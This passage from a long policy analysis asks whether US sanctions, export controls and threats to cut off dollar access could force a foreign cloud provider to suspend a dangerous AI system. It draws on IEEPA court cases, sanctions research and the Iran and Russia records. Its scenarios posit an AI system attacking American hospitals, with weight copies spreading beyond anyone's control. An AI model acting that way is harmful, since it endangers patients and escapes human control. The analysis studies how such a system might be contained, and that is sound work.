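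Their legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. It is unclear whether letting someone send questions to a model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS itself wrote in 2016 that potential access alone does not release a technology. Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to enough questions.

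Four members of Congress from both parties asked in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control. The general exemption from notice and comment may therefore not have covered everything Lutnick did.

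Restoration took far longer than the shutdown. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. Users had access again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

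No court ruled on any of this. Legion, an American legal-technology company with Canadian developers, sued on 23 June over the loss of Fable 5. It dropped the case after the government rescinded the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

Anthropic complied before disputing the order, so the weakness of the legal case did not delay the US government. But Anthropic is an American company, US prosecutors could reach its executives and assets, and no other government was ordering it to keep the models available. A Chinese cloud provider would differ in both respects.

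### What courts can block

IEEPA's clearest limit is a 1988 amendment, which Congress later widened, that bars the President from using the law to regulate, "directly or indirectly", trade in informational materials such as books, films and news. On 6 August 2020, President Trump signed orders under IEEPA against two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat. A judge in California blocked the WeChat restrictions on 19 September, mainly on free-speech grounds. A judge in Washington blocked the ban on new TikTok downloads on 27 September, hours before it was due to start, because it probably breached the limit on regulating informational materials. In December he also blocked the remaining TikTok restrictions, including those that would have stopped American firms from hosting the app.

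American users of a foreign AI system could make the same argument about its answers, and Legion made it about Fable 5. The argument would be weaker against sanctions on a provider for supporting attacks on hospitals, because the government would be targeting the attacks. The export-control statute also has no such exemption. Congress can also pass a separate law, as it did against TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

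A second limit is that OFAC may lack the power to block software that nobody owns. In August 2022, it listed Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency deposits to hide where they came from. The listing included blockchain programs that no one could alter or remove, and these kept running after they were listed. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the programs were not "property", so IEEPA gave OFAC no power to block them. The ruling wouldn't protect a cloud provider, which owns machines and bank accounts. It might matter if OFAC tried to list an AI model itself after copies had spread beyond anyone's control.

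In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs, so the President can't use an emergency order under that law to tax a country's exports until it cooperates. The ruling didn't affect his power to freeze property and forbid transactions, which matters much more for putting pressure on a single firm.

Chinese companies have had their best results against a different kind of list, the Pentagon's list of companies that it believes have ties to the Chinese military. American courts can review whether the Pentagon had enough evidence for a listing. It listed the phone maker Xiaomi in January 2021, which would have barred Americans from investing in the company. In March a judge found the evidence thin and suspended the restrictions, and in May the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi. Alibaba sued over its own listing in June 2026, and in late October a judge ruled in its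 favour and blocked certain restrictions, as Global Times reports, citing Reuters. BIS still put Apex on the Entity List a few weeks later.

Two other challengers, the sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI, failed to overturn Pentagon listings in 2025. Courts have disagreed about Anthropic, which the Pentagon labelled a risk to its supply chain. A California judge found that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A divided appeals court in Washington then held that the Pentagon was justified in excluding the company's models on security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

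Xiaomi took about eight weeks to win and Alibaba about four months, so a lawsuit is unlikely to stop an emergency order in its first days. But a provider that expects to win in two months, and can survive until then, has less reason to give in on the first day.

### A possible month in Case A

In this scenario, the system in Case A has begun attacking American hospitals. The US government already knows which provider is hosting the system, has decided to act and has enough evidence for a designation. The times in the table are estimates based on the procedures and cases above.

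| Time | What officials can sign or do | What banks and suppliers are likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Contact the provider and Beijing, and demand suspension | Nothing, since most don't yet know |
| Hours 1–24 | Send "is informed" letters to the main American suppliers | Recipients stop the shipments that the letters cover |
| Days 1–3 | Designate the provider under the cyber order | American banks freeze its property within hours; large foreign banks start checking their exposure |
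| Days 3–7 | Add the provider to the Entity List; sign a new executive order if the cyber order doesn't fit | Foreign banks and multinational customers take legal advice, and cautious ones refuse new business |
| Days 7–30 | Threaten the provider's banks with secondary sanctions; perhaps propose a section 311 rule | Many exposed partners leave; others wait for licences or look for ways round the measures |

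Officials could sign the main measures within a week. Most of the financial damage would come later, because banks outside the United States would first have to find their dealings with the provider, decide whether the threat applies to them and unwind their contracts. If officials had to identify the host or build the evidence from scratch, every step after the first phone call would be delayed, possibly by weeks.

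OFAC might also slow its own measure. A large provider serves thousands of businesses in many countries, and cutting them all off at once could close shops and clinics unconnected to the dangerous system. OFAC would probably issue a general licence to give these customers time to move elsewhere, as it gave Rusal's partners time to wind down their dealings in 2018. With an ordinary 30-day licence, the provider could keep receiving money for the whole month in the table.

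OFAC could instead make the licence depend on the suspension. It might allow the provider's other customers to keep paying only while the dangerous system stayed off, and withdraw the permission if the system came back on. The provider would then have a reason to shut the system down on the first day and keep it off. OFAC is not known to have set such a condition for an AI system, and someone would need a way to check from outside the country that the machines had stopped.

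## What studies of sanctions show about forcing a specific act

Political scientists have counted how often sanctions get a government what it demands, and economists have measured how much sanctions harm companies. Most of the counts concern demands on states, so they are a better guide to whether a cloud provider's home government would give way than to what the provider would do if the decision were its own.

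### How often sanctions succeed

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) made the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They studied 174 episodes between the First World War and 2000, and split some of them by target, aim or phase to make 204 observations. They gave each observation two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got its way and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 70 observations, or 34 per cent.

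A score of 9 can mean that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that the government only partly achieved. That standard may be fair for diplomacy, but it is too loose for judging whether sanctions can force a suspension. If a provider slowed the dangerous system down or moved it to a sister company's machines, the outcome might be scored 3 for partial compliance while the danger continued.

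Sanctions with modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded 51 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for attempts to change a regime or weaken a military power. A demand to let one private AI system be suspended won't seem modest to a government that regards the system as a military asset. Sanctions also succeeded more often between friendly states (46 per cent of cases) than between antagonists (19 per cent), and seven of the nine successes against antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it.

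In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined an earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the threat or the sanctions came before the concession, and nothing else explained the concession better. Five of the 40 successes met all three conditions.

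| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | White rule in Rhodesia ended under pressure from a guerrilla war |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 | Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel, then continued |
| The dispute was commercial | 6 | The United States wanted compensation for property that Peru had taken |
| The evidence was indeterminate | 3 | South Africa strangled Lesotho's economy while also raiding its territory |
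| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | The Soviet Union released six British prisoners |

Pape also removed wartime blockades, trade disputes and double entries from the full list. That left 85 cases and a success rate of 6 per cent.

Most of the gap between 34 and 6 per cent comes from the question each side asked. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions helped, even alongside military force, while Pape asked what they could achieve on their own. Pape's question is the right one if the states that want an AI system stopped have ruled out force. If they haven't, sanctions may still be worth imposing even if they only help.

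Pape excluded commercial disputes, arguing that a state in a trade dispute picks whichever option makes it richer, whereas the target of political sanctions accepts some loss of wealth to pursue its aims. A cloud provider with no orders from its government would behave more like the state in the trade dispute, so the 6 per cent figure probably understates how likely sanctions are to sway such a firm. It may be about right for a government that has decided to protect the AI system.

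Four of Pape's five successes involved a specific act. The Soviet Union freed the prisoners, South Korea cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, Canada kept its embassy in Tel Aviv, and El Salvador did not release three convicted murderers. But Pape doubted that the Soviet and Salvadoran governments had wanted to do anything else. South Korea is the closest parallel to suspending a dangerous AI system, because it gave up a valuable technology. Pape credited sanctions in that case mainly because he lacked firm evidence for another explanation.

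None of these studies suggests that governments give way within days. Successful episodes in Hufbauer and colleagues' data lasted 4.4 years on average, and those with modest demands still averaged 3.5 years. The eight cases that Pape judged successful or indeterminate averaged 14 months. A firm can move faster than a government, as TSMC did when it stopped supplying some Chinese customers, but only if its own government lets it.

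### The targets that yield early

Counting only the sanctions a government imposed can make sanctions look less effective than they are. This is a selection effect, because the easiest targets give in to the threat and are never counted. Suppose Washington makes 100 demands, each backed by a threat of sanctions. Forty targets give in at once, and Washington sanctions the other 60, of which 15 eventually comply. A study of only the imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 25 per cent, although Washington got its way in 55 of the 100 cases.

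Hufbauer and colleagues included only 11 threats that never led to sanctions. Nine succeeded, but the researchers called these "easy victories" over targets that were probably inclined to change course anyway. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, built a much larger dataset to include more threats of this kind. Of its 1,412 cases, 845 led to sanctions and 567 ended with a threat alone. A threat that ended without sanctions may have worked, or the sender may have lost interest. Morgan and colleagues treated a threat as over if they found no mention of it for a year. Nearly half of all their cases were purely about trade.

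In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) compared threats with imposed sanctions, using an earlier version of the data that covered 1971 to 2000. Their sample included 664 threats, and by their totals the sender carried out half of them. They took 18 factors that scholars had linked to success and ran a regression for every possible combination, more than 262,000 in all. Two factors were reliably associated with success for both threats and imposed sanctions: severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution. Like Hufbauer and colleagues, they counted partial compliance as success, along with negotiated settlements.

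Pape found no significant link between a target's economic losses and whether sanctions succeeded. But only five of his 85 cases were successes, so he had little chance of detecting a link, and the larger study deserves more weight on this point. That study supports the chokepoint view's claim that the size of the threatened loss matters. The finding about institutions is less encouraging in Case A, because China can veto action by the UN Security Council.

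Selection can also make threats look more effective than they would be in an emergency. Governments can usually choose their disputes, and they may save threats for targets they expect to give in. Washington couldn't choose which country a dangerous AI system was running in. The success rate of past threats is therefore a doubtful guide to whether a threat would work against a large Chinese provider, even if it corrects some of the pessimism about imposed sanctions.

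### Damage to firms and help from the state

Sanctions can hurt individual companies. In *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2020) studied the American and European measures that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. They compared more than 500 firms that were under sanctions, or tied to a person who was, with over 80,000 similar firms that were not. In slides on the study, Ahn reported that the sanctioned firms lost about a quarter of their operating revenue, half the value of their assets and a third of their employees relative to their peers. In an article for Russia Matters, he put the lost revenue at roughly $95 billion. Losses were larger in industries that relied on Western services, which suggests that a cloud provider using American software and technical support could suffer heavy losses.

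Ahn and Ludema use "shield" to mean the help that a government gives to firms it considers strategic. They found that these firms in Russia consistently did better than other sanctioned firms. The protection cost the Russian state money, so sanctions still hurt Russia, but part of the loss moved from the firms to the government. If a non-cooperating state values a dangerous AI system, it will probably protect the firm that hosts the system.

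Another study, University of Florida's *Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked* (2023), found that the harm from the measures after 2014 didn't last. Targeted firms suffered modest losses, then reorganised their subsidiaries, changed their supply chains or turned to the state for help. The two studies disagree about the size of the damage, but both found that firms lost revenue and staff and that the state could limit the harm. Neither tested whether a firm performed an act that Washington had demanded of it. The sanctions aimed to change the Kremlin's conduct, and the companies could not have ended the occupation of Crimea by themselves.

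Foreign companies deciding whether to leave Russia after the 2022 invasion faced a choice closer to a host's, because each could suspend its own business. Pham, a doctoral student at Duke University, examined more than 1,300 multinationals and found that those with more assets in Russia, and those in extractive industries such as oil and mining, were less likely to suspend operations. This suggests that a Chinese cloud provider would be reluctant to defy Beijing, since most of its machines, staff and customers are in China. The comparison is loose, because multinationals in Russia also faced pressure from customers and employees at home.

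### What a demand needs

A simple model helps to connect this evidence to suspension. Suppose a firm expects American penalties to cost it *L*, after any help from its own government. It thinks there is a probability *p* of suffering them if it refuses to suspend the system, and a probability *r* of suffering them even if it complies. Complying would cost it *D*, including lost business and punishment at home. A firm that cares only about money will comply if:

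(*p* − *r*) × *L* > *D*

As an invented example, if *L* is $5 billion, *p* is 80 per cent and *r* is 30 per cent, the threat is worth $2.5 billion to the firm. Reducing *r* to 10 per cent raises that to $3.5 billion, the same effect as raising the threatened loss, *L*, to $7 billion. If the home government instead covers $2 billion of the loss, the original threat is worth only $1.5 billion.

For a threat to obtain suspension, the demand has to meet four conditions:

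- **A clear act.** The firm must know exactly what it has to do, and when it has done enough.
- **A way to verify it.** The sanctioning government must be able to tell compliance from a pretence, or it will have no sound basis for sparing the firm.
- **A credible promise of relief.** The firm must believe that compliance will prevent or end the penalties. In the model, this means a low *r*.
- **A high enough cost.** The expected loss from refusing must exceed the cost of disobeying the home government and losing the customer.

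Believable resolve also matters because it raises *p*. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* found that threats worked better when the threatened sanctions would cost the target more. Threats also did better relative to imposed sanctions when there was less uncertainty and the sender was more publicly committed.

### "Switch this system off within 72 hours"

Washington could probably tell a provider clearly what to do if it knew where the system was running. A demand to "switch this system off" would be too vague, because a provider sees accounts, machines and jobs, and may not know which model a customer is using. A usable demand would list the accounts and require the provider to stop every job under them, isolate the stored files and refuse the operator new machines. If the system had already spread to accounts that Washington hadn't found, it could keep running even if the provider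 complied fully.

Washington can most easily keep a promise of relief before any penalty takes effect, because it need only hold back. Removing penalties afterwards is slower. The prospect of relief helped persuade Libya to surrender two suspects in the bombing of a Pan Am airliner, but only in 1999, seven years after the UN imposed sanctions. Companies can also win relief, as Rusal did when it met American terms and was removed from the SDN List. Hufbauer and colleagues, like Fishman, advise against tightening sanctions gradually. In this case, Washington could prepare the full set of measures and show them to the provider, but delay imposing them until the deadline.

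If several governments threaten sanctions together, the provider needs all of them to promise relief if it complies. IAI (2026), an Italian foreign-policy institute, argues that sanctions work best as leverage when governments also lift them together, and warns that cooperation between America and Europe is declining steeply. Governments also need to be able to reverse the relief, as they could with a licence tied to the suspension. But a provider will trust the promise less if it expects a new demand every month.

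Verifying the suspension is much harder. A government may break its promise, as Taiwan did when it reprocessed nuclear fuel after promising to stop. Analysts outside the country might see that the AI system no longer answered messages or that its network traffic had ended, but the system could still be computing without contacting anyone. The data centre's power use would prove little if thousands of other customers shared the site. Inspectors could check the machines and their logs, but the home government would have to admit them within three days.

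A provider can't prove that no copy of an AI system is still running. The system's weights are files, which someone may have copied months earlier to a machine the provider doesn't know about. The provider can open its own storage to inspection, but it can't show what every former employee, customer or thief has kept. If sanctions relief depends on such proof, the provider can't earn it by complying. In the model, *r* then rises towards *p*, and the provider has no reason to comply. Washington would do better to demand only what the provider controls and to pursue other copies separately. The provider could then meet the demand, but a successful threat might remove only one of several running copies.

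Whether the cost condition is met depends on the case. In Case A, Beijing could raise *D* by threatening to jail the provider's managers, and lower *L* by covering part of its losses. In Case C, neither the data centre's owner nor its government wants a dispute with Washington, so *D* may be low enough for a threat to work in time. The small hosting firm in Case B has little left to lose, so its *L* is close to zero, and even a clear demand with a believable promise of relief would give it little reason to obey.

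## Dollar access and secondary sanctions: the Iran record

The American campaign against Iran is the longest test of whether threatening foreign firms' access to dollars can make them act. Since 2010 it has reached banks, oil companies, shipowners and an oil port, many of which had little or no business in the United States. It could reach them because of how dollars move between countries.

### How a dollar payment travels

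Suppose a Brazilian retailer rents servers from the large Chinese cloud provider in Case A and owes it $100,000.

1. The retailer tells its bank in São Paulo to pay, and the bank deducts the money from the retailer's account.
2. The São Paulo bank sends a SWIFT message to a New York bank where it has a correspondent account.
3. The New York bank takes $100,000 from that account and passes it to a second New York bank, which holds dollars for the provider's Chinese bank. It uses CHIPS, a private clearing system that offsets large banks' payments against each other, or Fedwire, which the US Federal Reserve runs.
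4. The second New York bank adds $100,000 to the Chinese bank's correspondent account.
5. It then notifies the Chinese bank, which credits the provider.

The dollars never leave the United States. The only thing that changes is which foreign bank has a claim on which New York bank.

A US order can interrupt this payment in several places. If OFAC has put the provider on the SDN List, the first New York bank has to freeze the $100,000 when it sees the provider's name. The retailer has then paid, but the provider has received nothing, and neither can recover the money without OFAC's permission. If OFAC has instead closed the Chinese bank's correspondent accounts, step 4 fails because there is no account to credit. The Chinese bank could ask another foreign bank to receive the money for it, but that bank would risk losing its own correspondent accounts.

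Cutting the Chinese bank off from SWIFT would stop its SWIFT messages, although the banks could still send instructions by slower means. Some dollar payments settle in Hong Kong through accounts at HSBC, so they may never pass through New York individually, but HSBC also needs access to American banking.

If the invoice is in yuan, the São Paulo bank can buy yuan and pay through a Chinese clearing bank, perhaps using CIPS, China's payment system. No American bank handles the money, so none can freeze it. Bloomberg's *China's unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026) points out that yuan payments are also less visible to US authorities. But if Washington learns of the payment, it can still impose secondary sanctions on the banks that handled it by closing their dollar accounts.

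The threat of losing access to dollars can reach a hosting firm with no American customers through its bank. If the bank earns $50,000 a year from the firm and $200 million a year from customers who need dollars, a 1 per cent chance of losing the dollar business costs it $2 million on average, 40 times what it earns from the firm. The bank may therefore close the firm's account even if it thinks the loss is unlikely and believes the firm has done nothing wrong.

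### The first campaign, 2010–2015

The Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act (CISADA), signed in July 2010, let the Treasury close or restrict the US correspondent accounts of any foreign bank that knowingly handled significant business for Iranian banks on its sanctions list. Cohen (2013), then the Treasury official in charge of sanctions, said in his Senate testimony, *Iran Sanctions*, that the law's existence had been enough to drive the "overwhelming majority of banks" away from such business. By then the Treasury had used the law against only two foreign banks.

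A second law, signed in December 2011, targeted Iran's oil revenue. Section 1245 of that year's defence act threatened to penalise foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, which collected most of that revenue. Banks could be exempted if their country was significantly reducing its purchases of Iranian crude. Cohen explained that Congress designed the law to produce gradual cuts because a sudden one might have raised the oil price and made Iran richer. From February 2013, buyers who used the exception also had to keep their payments for Iranian oil in their own country, where Iran could spend the money only on local or humanitarian goods.

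The fastest action of the campaign came from the EU, which on 15 March 2012 banned companies from supplying financial messaging to Iranian banks it had sanctioned. Swift (2012) announced the same day that it would disconnect them at 16:00 GMT on 17 March. About 30 banks lost the service, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). This is a good parallel to suspending an AI system, since an infrastructure company switched off particular customers at a set time. But Swift is a Belgian company and was acting on an order from its own authorities. Its chief executive said the EU decision "forces Swift to take action".

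The Treasury penalised two foreign banks, which responded very differently. On 31 July 2012, it gave American banks ten days to close any correspondent accounts they held for China's Bank of Kunlun and Iraq's Elaf Islamic Bank. It also put both on a special list of foreign banks, according to OFAC's *Release of Iran Executive Order* (2012). This penalty was narrower than an SDN listing because American banks did not have to freeze the two banks' assets or reject every payment involving them, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Expands US Extraterritorial Sanctions on Iran's Petroleum Sales* (2012).

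Elaf, a private bank, "immediately" contacted the Treasury and froze the accounts of the Iranian bank it had been serving, RFE/RL reported. Although Washington had wanted this specific step, Elaf waited nearly ten months before the Treasury lifted the penalty on 17 May 2013.

Kunlun had more at stake in Iran. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Kunlun Bank in China and Elaf Bank in Iraq* (2012) alleges that it provided services worth hundreds of millions of dollars to more than six sanctioned Iranian banks, including about $100 million in transfers for one of them in early 2012. Kunlun belonged to the group that owns PetroChina, a Chinese state oil company, and it did not give up its Iranian business. Asia Times (2026) cites Chinese media reports that it kept settling Iranian oil trade through CIPS and by offsetting what each side owed the other. The penalty was still in force in December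 2020, and Kunlun and Elaf were still the only banks OFAC had punished in this way, according to *OFAC Iran FAQ 207*.

After Kunlun lost its dollar accounts, Washington had much less left to threaten it with. China could send Iranian payments through that one bank while its larger banks kept their access to dollars.

Iran's crude exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012 and 1.1 million in the first nine months of 2013, according to EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The threat to banks doesn't explain the whole decline, because the EU had also banned imports of Iranian oil and stopped European insurers from covering tankers that carried it. EIA judged the insurance ban "particularly effective", since it forced even Asian buyers to halt imports temporarily.

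The Iranian government took much longer to change course. In June 2013, nearly three years after CISADA, Cohen told senators that Iran had not changed its "fundamental strategic calculus" on the nuclear programme. The number of installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, rose from roughly 9,000 in 2010, by international inspectors' count, to about 19,000 by late 2013. Iran accepted an interim freeze in November 2013, after electing a more conciliatory president. In July 2015 it accepted a fuller agreement that still let it run about 5,000 centrifuges.

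Katzman acknowledges in *Iran Sanctions*, a report for the US Congress, that many experts give sanctions some of the credit for the 2015 nuclear agreement. The agreement was a substantial diplomatic result, but it is a discouraging model for stopping a dangerous AI system. Iran's centrifuges, which the US most wanted to stop, roughly doubled in number as the sanctions tightened.

### How quickly firms left in 2018

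On 8 May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement and said he would restore the sanctions. OFAC gave foreign firms 90 or 180 days to wind down their business with Iran, depending on the type of business. Many large firms chose between the Iranian and US markets well before their deadlines.

| Company | What it did | Days after 8 May |
|---|---|---|
| Total (French oil) | Said it would leave a large gas project unless Washington exempted it | 8 |
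| Maersk (Danish shipping) | Said it would wind down its Iranian business | 9 |
| PSA (French cars) | Began suspending its joint ventures | 27 |
| Daimler (German vehicles) | Announced that it had stopped its Iranian activities | 91 |
| SWIFT | Announced that it was suspending some Iranian banks | 181 |

Total's explanation for leaving Iran closely matches the chokepoint view. American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing. It had over $10 billion invested in the United States and had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. In August, about 15 weeks after Trump's announcement, Iran's oil minister said Total had formally left. Maersk's chief executive said a company with large American operations couldn't also do business in Iran.

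The EU opposed these sanctions and had revived a law forbidding European firms to obey them, but the firms left Iran anyway. SWIFT had disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 on an EU order; in 2018 it did so without one. It said it was protecting the stability of the financial system and did not say it was obeying the US government. European governments disliked the outcome but were not prepared to seize SWIFT's computers or jail its managers to prevent it.

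Total and Maersk took eight or nine days to announce that they would leave Iran. They then used some of the months OFAC allowed for leaving, because Total had to hand over a project and Maersk had contracts to finish. A cloud provider can end a computing job in minutes once it has decided to, so the time the two firms took to announce their decisions is a better guide to how quickly a provider might suspend an AI system than the time they took to leave. However, both firms had known since January that Trump might withdraw from the nuclear deal, which gave them time to prepare.

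The effect on Iran's government was worse than in the first campaign. Iran initially kept to the agreement, but it began breaking the limits in mid-2019 and by April 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, above the agreed limit of 3.67 per cent.

### COSCO and the recovery of Iran's oil sales

Washington let eight governments keep buying Iranian oil for six months, then ended these exceptions in May 2019. On 25 September, OFAC sanctioned two units of COSCO, a Chinese state shipping group, for carrying Iranian oil. One operated tankers and the other managed ships and crews.

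OFAC did not list COSCO's parent company, but oil traders began avoiding the group's other tankers too. Supertanker hire rates rose several-fold within weeks, partly because so many ships had become risky to charter. In October, OFAC issued a general licence for winding down business with the tanker unit, and later extended it. On 31 January 2020, about two weeks after the United States and China signed a trade deal, OFAC took the tanker unit off the list but kept the ship manager on it.

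The penalty worked almost at once on COSCO's customers, and the disruption spread far beyond the intended target. OFAC had to soften the measure within a month, and the tanker unit's listing lasted only four months.

Iran's exports fell to a low point in 2020, but EIA's *Iran's crude oil production fell to an almost 40-year low in 2020* (2021) attributes that year's low output to the pandemic as well as sanctions. Sales then recovered while the sanctions stayed in place. The estimates below come from EIA's *Report on Iranian Petroleum and Petroleum Products Exports* (2025), which relies on commercial tanker tracking for the volumes. They are uncertain because many ships hide their movements.

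| Year | Exports (thousand barrels a day) | Of which to China | Revenue ($ billion, before discounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,014 | 597 | 51 |
| 2019 | 704 | 303 | 11 |
| 2020 | 370 | 311 | 5 |
| 2021 | 846 | 706 | 19 |
| 2022 | 992 | 834 | 38 |
| 2023 | 1,327 | 1,189 | 42 |
| 2024 | 1,483 | 1,444 | 43 |

By 2024, China was taking about 97 per cent of Iran's crude exports. China's big state refiners have avoided Iranian oil since 2019, according to traders cited in Hindustan Times' *US sanctions on China's Hengli mark escalation in Iran oil crackdown*. The main buyers are small independent refineries known as "teapots". Iran had to offer them a discount. In September 2023, trade reports put its light crude $13 a barrel below the international benchmark.

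An advocacy group quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Petroleum Exports to China and U.S. Sanctions* (2025) says the teapots are hard to identify and have little exposure to the American financial system. But the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Warns of Sanctions Risks Linked to China-Based Independent "Teapot" Oil Refineries* says that some have made dollar payments through American banks and bought American goods. Even so, a refinery that sells petrol in China for yuan can do without American banks and goods much more easily than Total could.

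Bloomberg reports that Beijing condemned American sanctions in public but quietly let its largest companies comply with them. So the state refiners weren't defying their government when they stayed away from Iranian oil. Beijing could tolerate their caution because independent "teapot" refiners were importing the oil.

### The oil terminal that stood idle

From March 2025, OFAC sanctioned independent Chinese refineries, known as teapots, and the ports that served them. Hindustan Times reports that the first refineries sanctioned had trouble receiving crude and that two of them began selling their products under other names. Five of the first six Chinese terminals that the US sanctioned for taking Iranian crude stopped operating, according to shipping and port sources cited by S&P Global.

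The largest case came on 9 October 2025, when OFAC listed the Rizhao Shihua terminal in Shandong province (Reuters, 2025). The terminal handled about a tenth of China's oil imports, according to figures in Energy Connects' *Oil Tankers Divert From China's Rizhao Port After US Sanctions* (2025). The Chinese state refiner Sinopec owned half of the terminal through a subsidiary and received a fifth of its imported crude there.

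Customers reacted over the weekend. A supertanker bound for Rizhao changed course, and Sinopec told about half a dozen refineries to cut their processing rates, according to Reuters' *Sinopec Diverts Supertanker From US-sanctioned Port* (2025). The terminal then stood idle for months because shipowners and traders feared secondary sanctions. In late February 2026, Sinopec's subsidiary announced that the terminal company was being liquidated and had sold its assets for about $350 million. A local port operator had taken over Sinopec's stake, according to sources cited in Chen's *New ownership restarts US-sanctioned Chinese oil port*. One of the first tankers to unload after the change docked on 28 February with about two million barrels of Iranian oil.

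Washington had stopped a large terminal inside China for more than four months without Beijing's help. No other episode in the Iran record comes as close to a forced suspension. But the terminal stopped because every delivery required another shipowner to risk going there. A data centre with its machines already installed doesn't depend on regular deliveries in the same way.

The listing had halted both the terminal's ordinary trade and its Iranian trade, but the new owner resumed taking Iranian oil almost immediately. If a listed provider similarly sold its data centre to a local buyer, the AI system might never have to stop.

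### Sanctions, war and blockade in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran still exported nearly 1.9 million barrels of crude a day in March, according to estimates in Gulf News' *Tightened sanctions and shipping curbs slash Tehran's crude flows to six-year low*. On 13 April, the US Navy began intercepting ships going to and from Iranian ports. Exports averaged 1.34 million barrels a day in April and 209,000 in May.

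The blockade probably caused most of the fall in Iran's oil exports, although Gulf News credits the sanctions as well. Sanctions had been in force for years while exports were growing. Chinese imports of Iranian crude were still about 1.1 million barrels a day in May, roughly five times what Iran was exporting, because buyers were using oil already at sea. Stocks on ships fell from around 190 million barrels in late April to about 147 million by early June, when they should have grown if sanctions had frightened off the buyers.

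Sanctions may still have had some effect. In April, the Treasury listed Hengli, a much larger refiner than the teapots, and warned two Chinese banks about Iranian business. A 30-day American waiver for Iranian oil already on ships, which may have raised purchases earlier in the spring, ended shortly before the Hengli listing. Weak profit margins had also led independent Chinese refiners to process less oil, which reduced demand for reasons unrelated to American policy. These changes overlapped, and no published estimate separates their effects.

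In August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened further secondary sanctions but did not impose them on China's large banks. WXXI News' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent unveils new U.S. economic sanctions to isolate Iran* (2026) quotes Alan Eyre, who helped negotiate the 2015 agreement, as saying that "there are no new sanctions that are effective". The United States has also had to send its navy to enforce its sanctions, which goes beyond economic pressure.

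### Foreign banks and Russia in 2024

Russia offers a test with a clearer starting date than Iran, whose trading partners had years to adapt to sanctions. On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed an order against foreign banks serving Russia's military-industrial base. It threatened them with the loss of their US correspondent accounts or a full asset freeze, even if they hadn't known what the payments were for.

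Turkish banks began delaying payments and closing Russian companies' accounts in January. By early February, Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, which many Chinese exporters used for trade with Russia, was telling clients it would stop this business. By March, some banks in the United Arab Emirates had restricted accounts linked to Russian trade, and Russian oil companies were waiting weeks or months for money from all three countries.

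Much of this was over-compliance. Banks refused payments for ordinary consumer goods because checking each shipment for military uses cost more than the business was worth. In the first quarter of 2024, Turkish exports to Russia were about a third lower than a year earlier. Chinese exports to Russia fell by about 16 per cent in March. The United States isn't known to have penalised any Chinese, Turkish or Emirati bank under the order that year.

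Traders then found other routes. They used small regional banks with little American business, paid agents in third countries, or offset Chinese exports against Russian ones so that less money had to cross the border. These methods were slow and could add several per cent to the cost of a deal, but trade between China and Russia reached a record of about $245 billion in 2024.

Large Chinese companies remained sensitive to new American measures. Washington sanctioned Russia's two biggest oil companies in October 2025, and within about two weeks Chinese state and private refiners had halted seaborne imports from Russia's Far East, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Chinese oil refiners shunning Russian imports to comply with US sanctions* (2025). But a firm that is already under sanctions can become more reliant on the trade it was punished for. After Britain and the EU sanctioned the Chinese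 refiner Yulong for dealing in Russian oil, its other suppliers, foreign customers and banks left, and it came to depend more on Russian oil, according to Hindustan Times. Sanctioning a cloud provider could similarly leave it more dependent on the government that wants the AI system to keep running.

### What carries over to cloud and hosting firms

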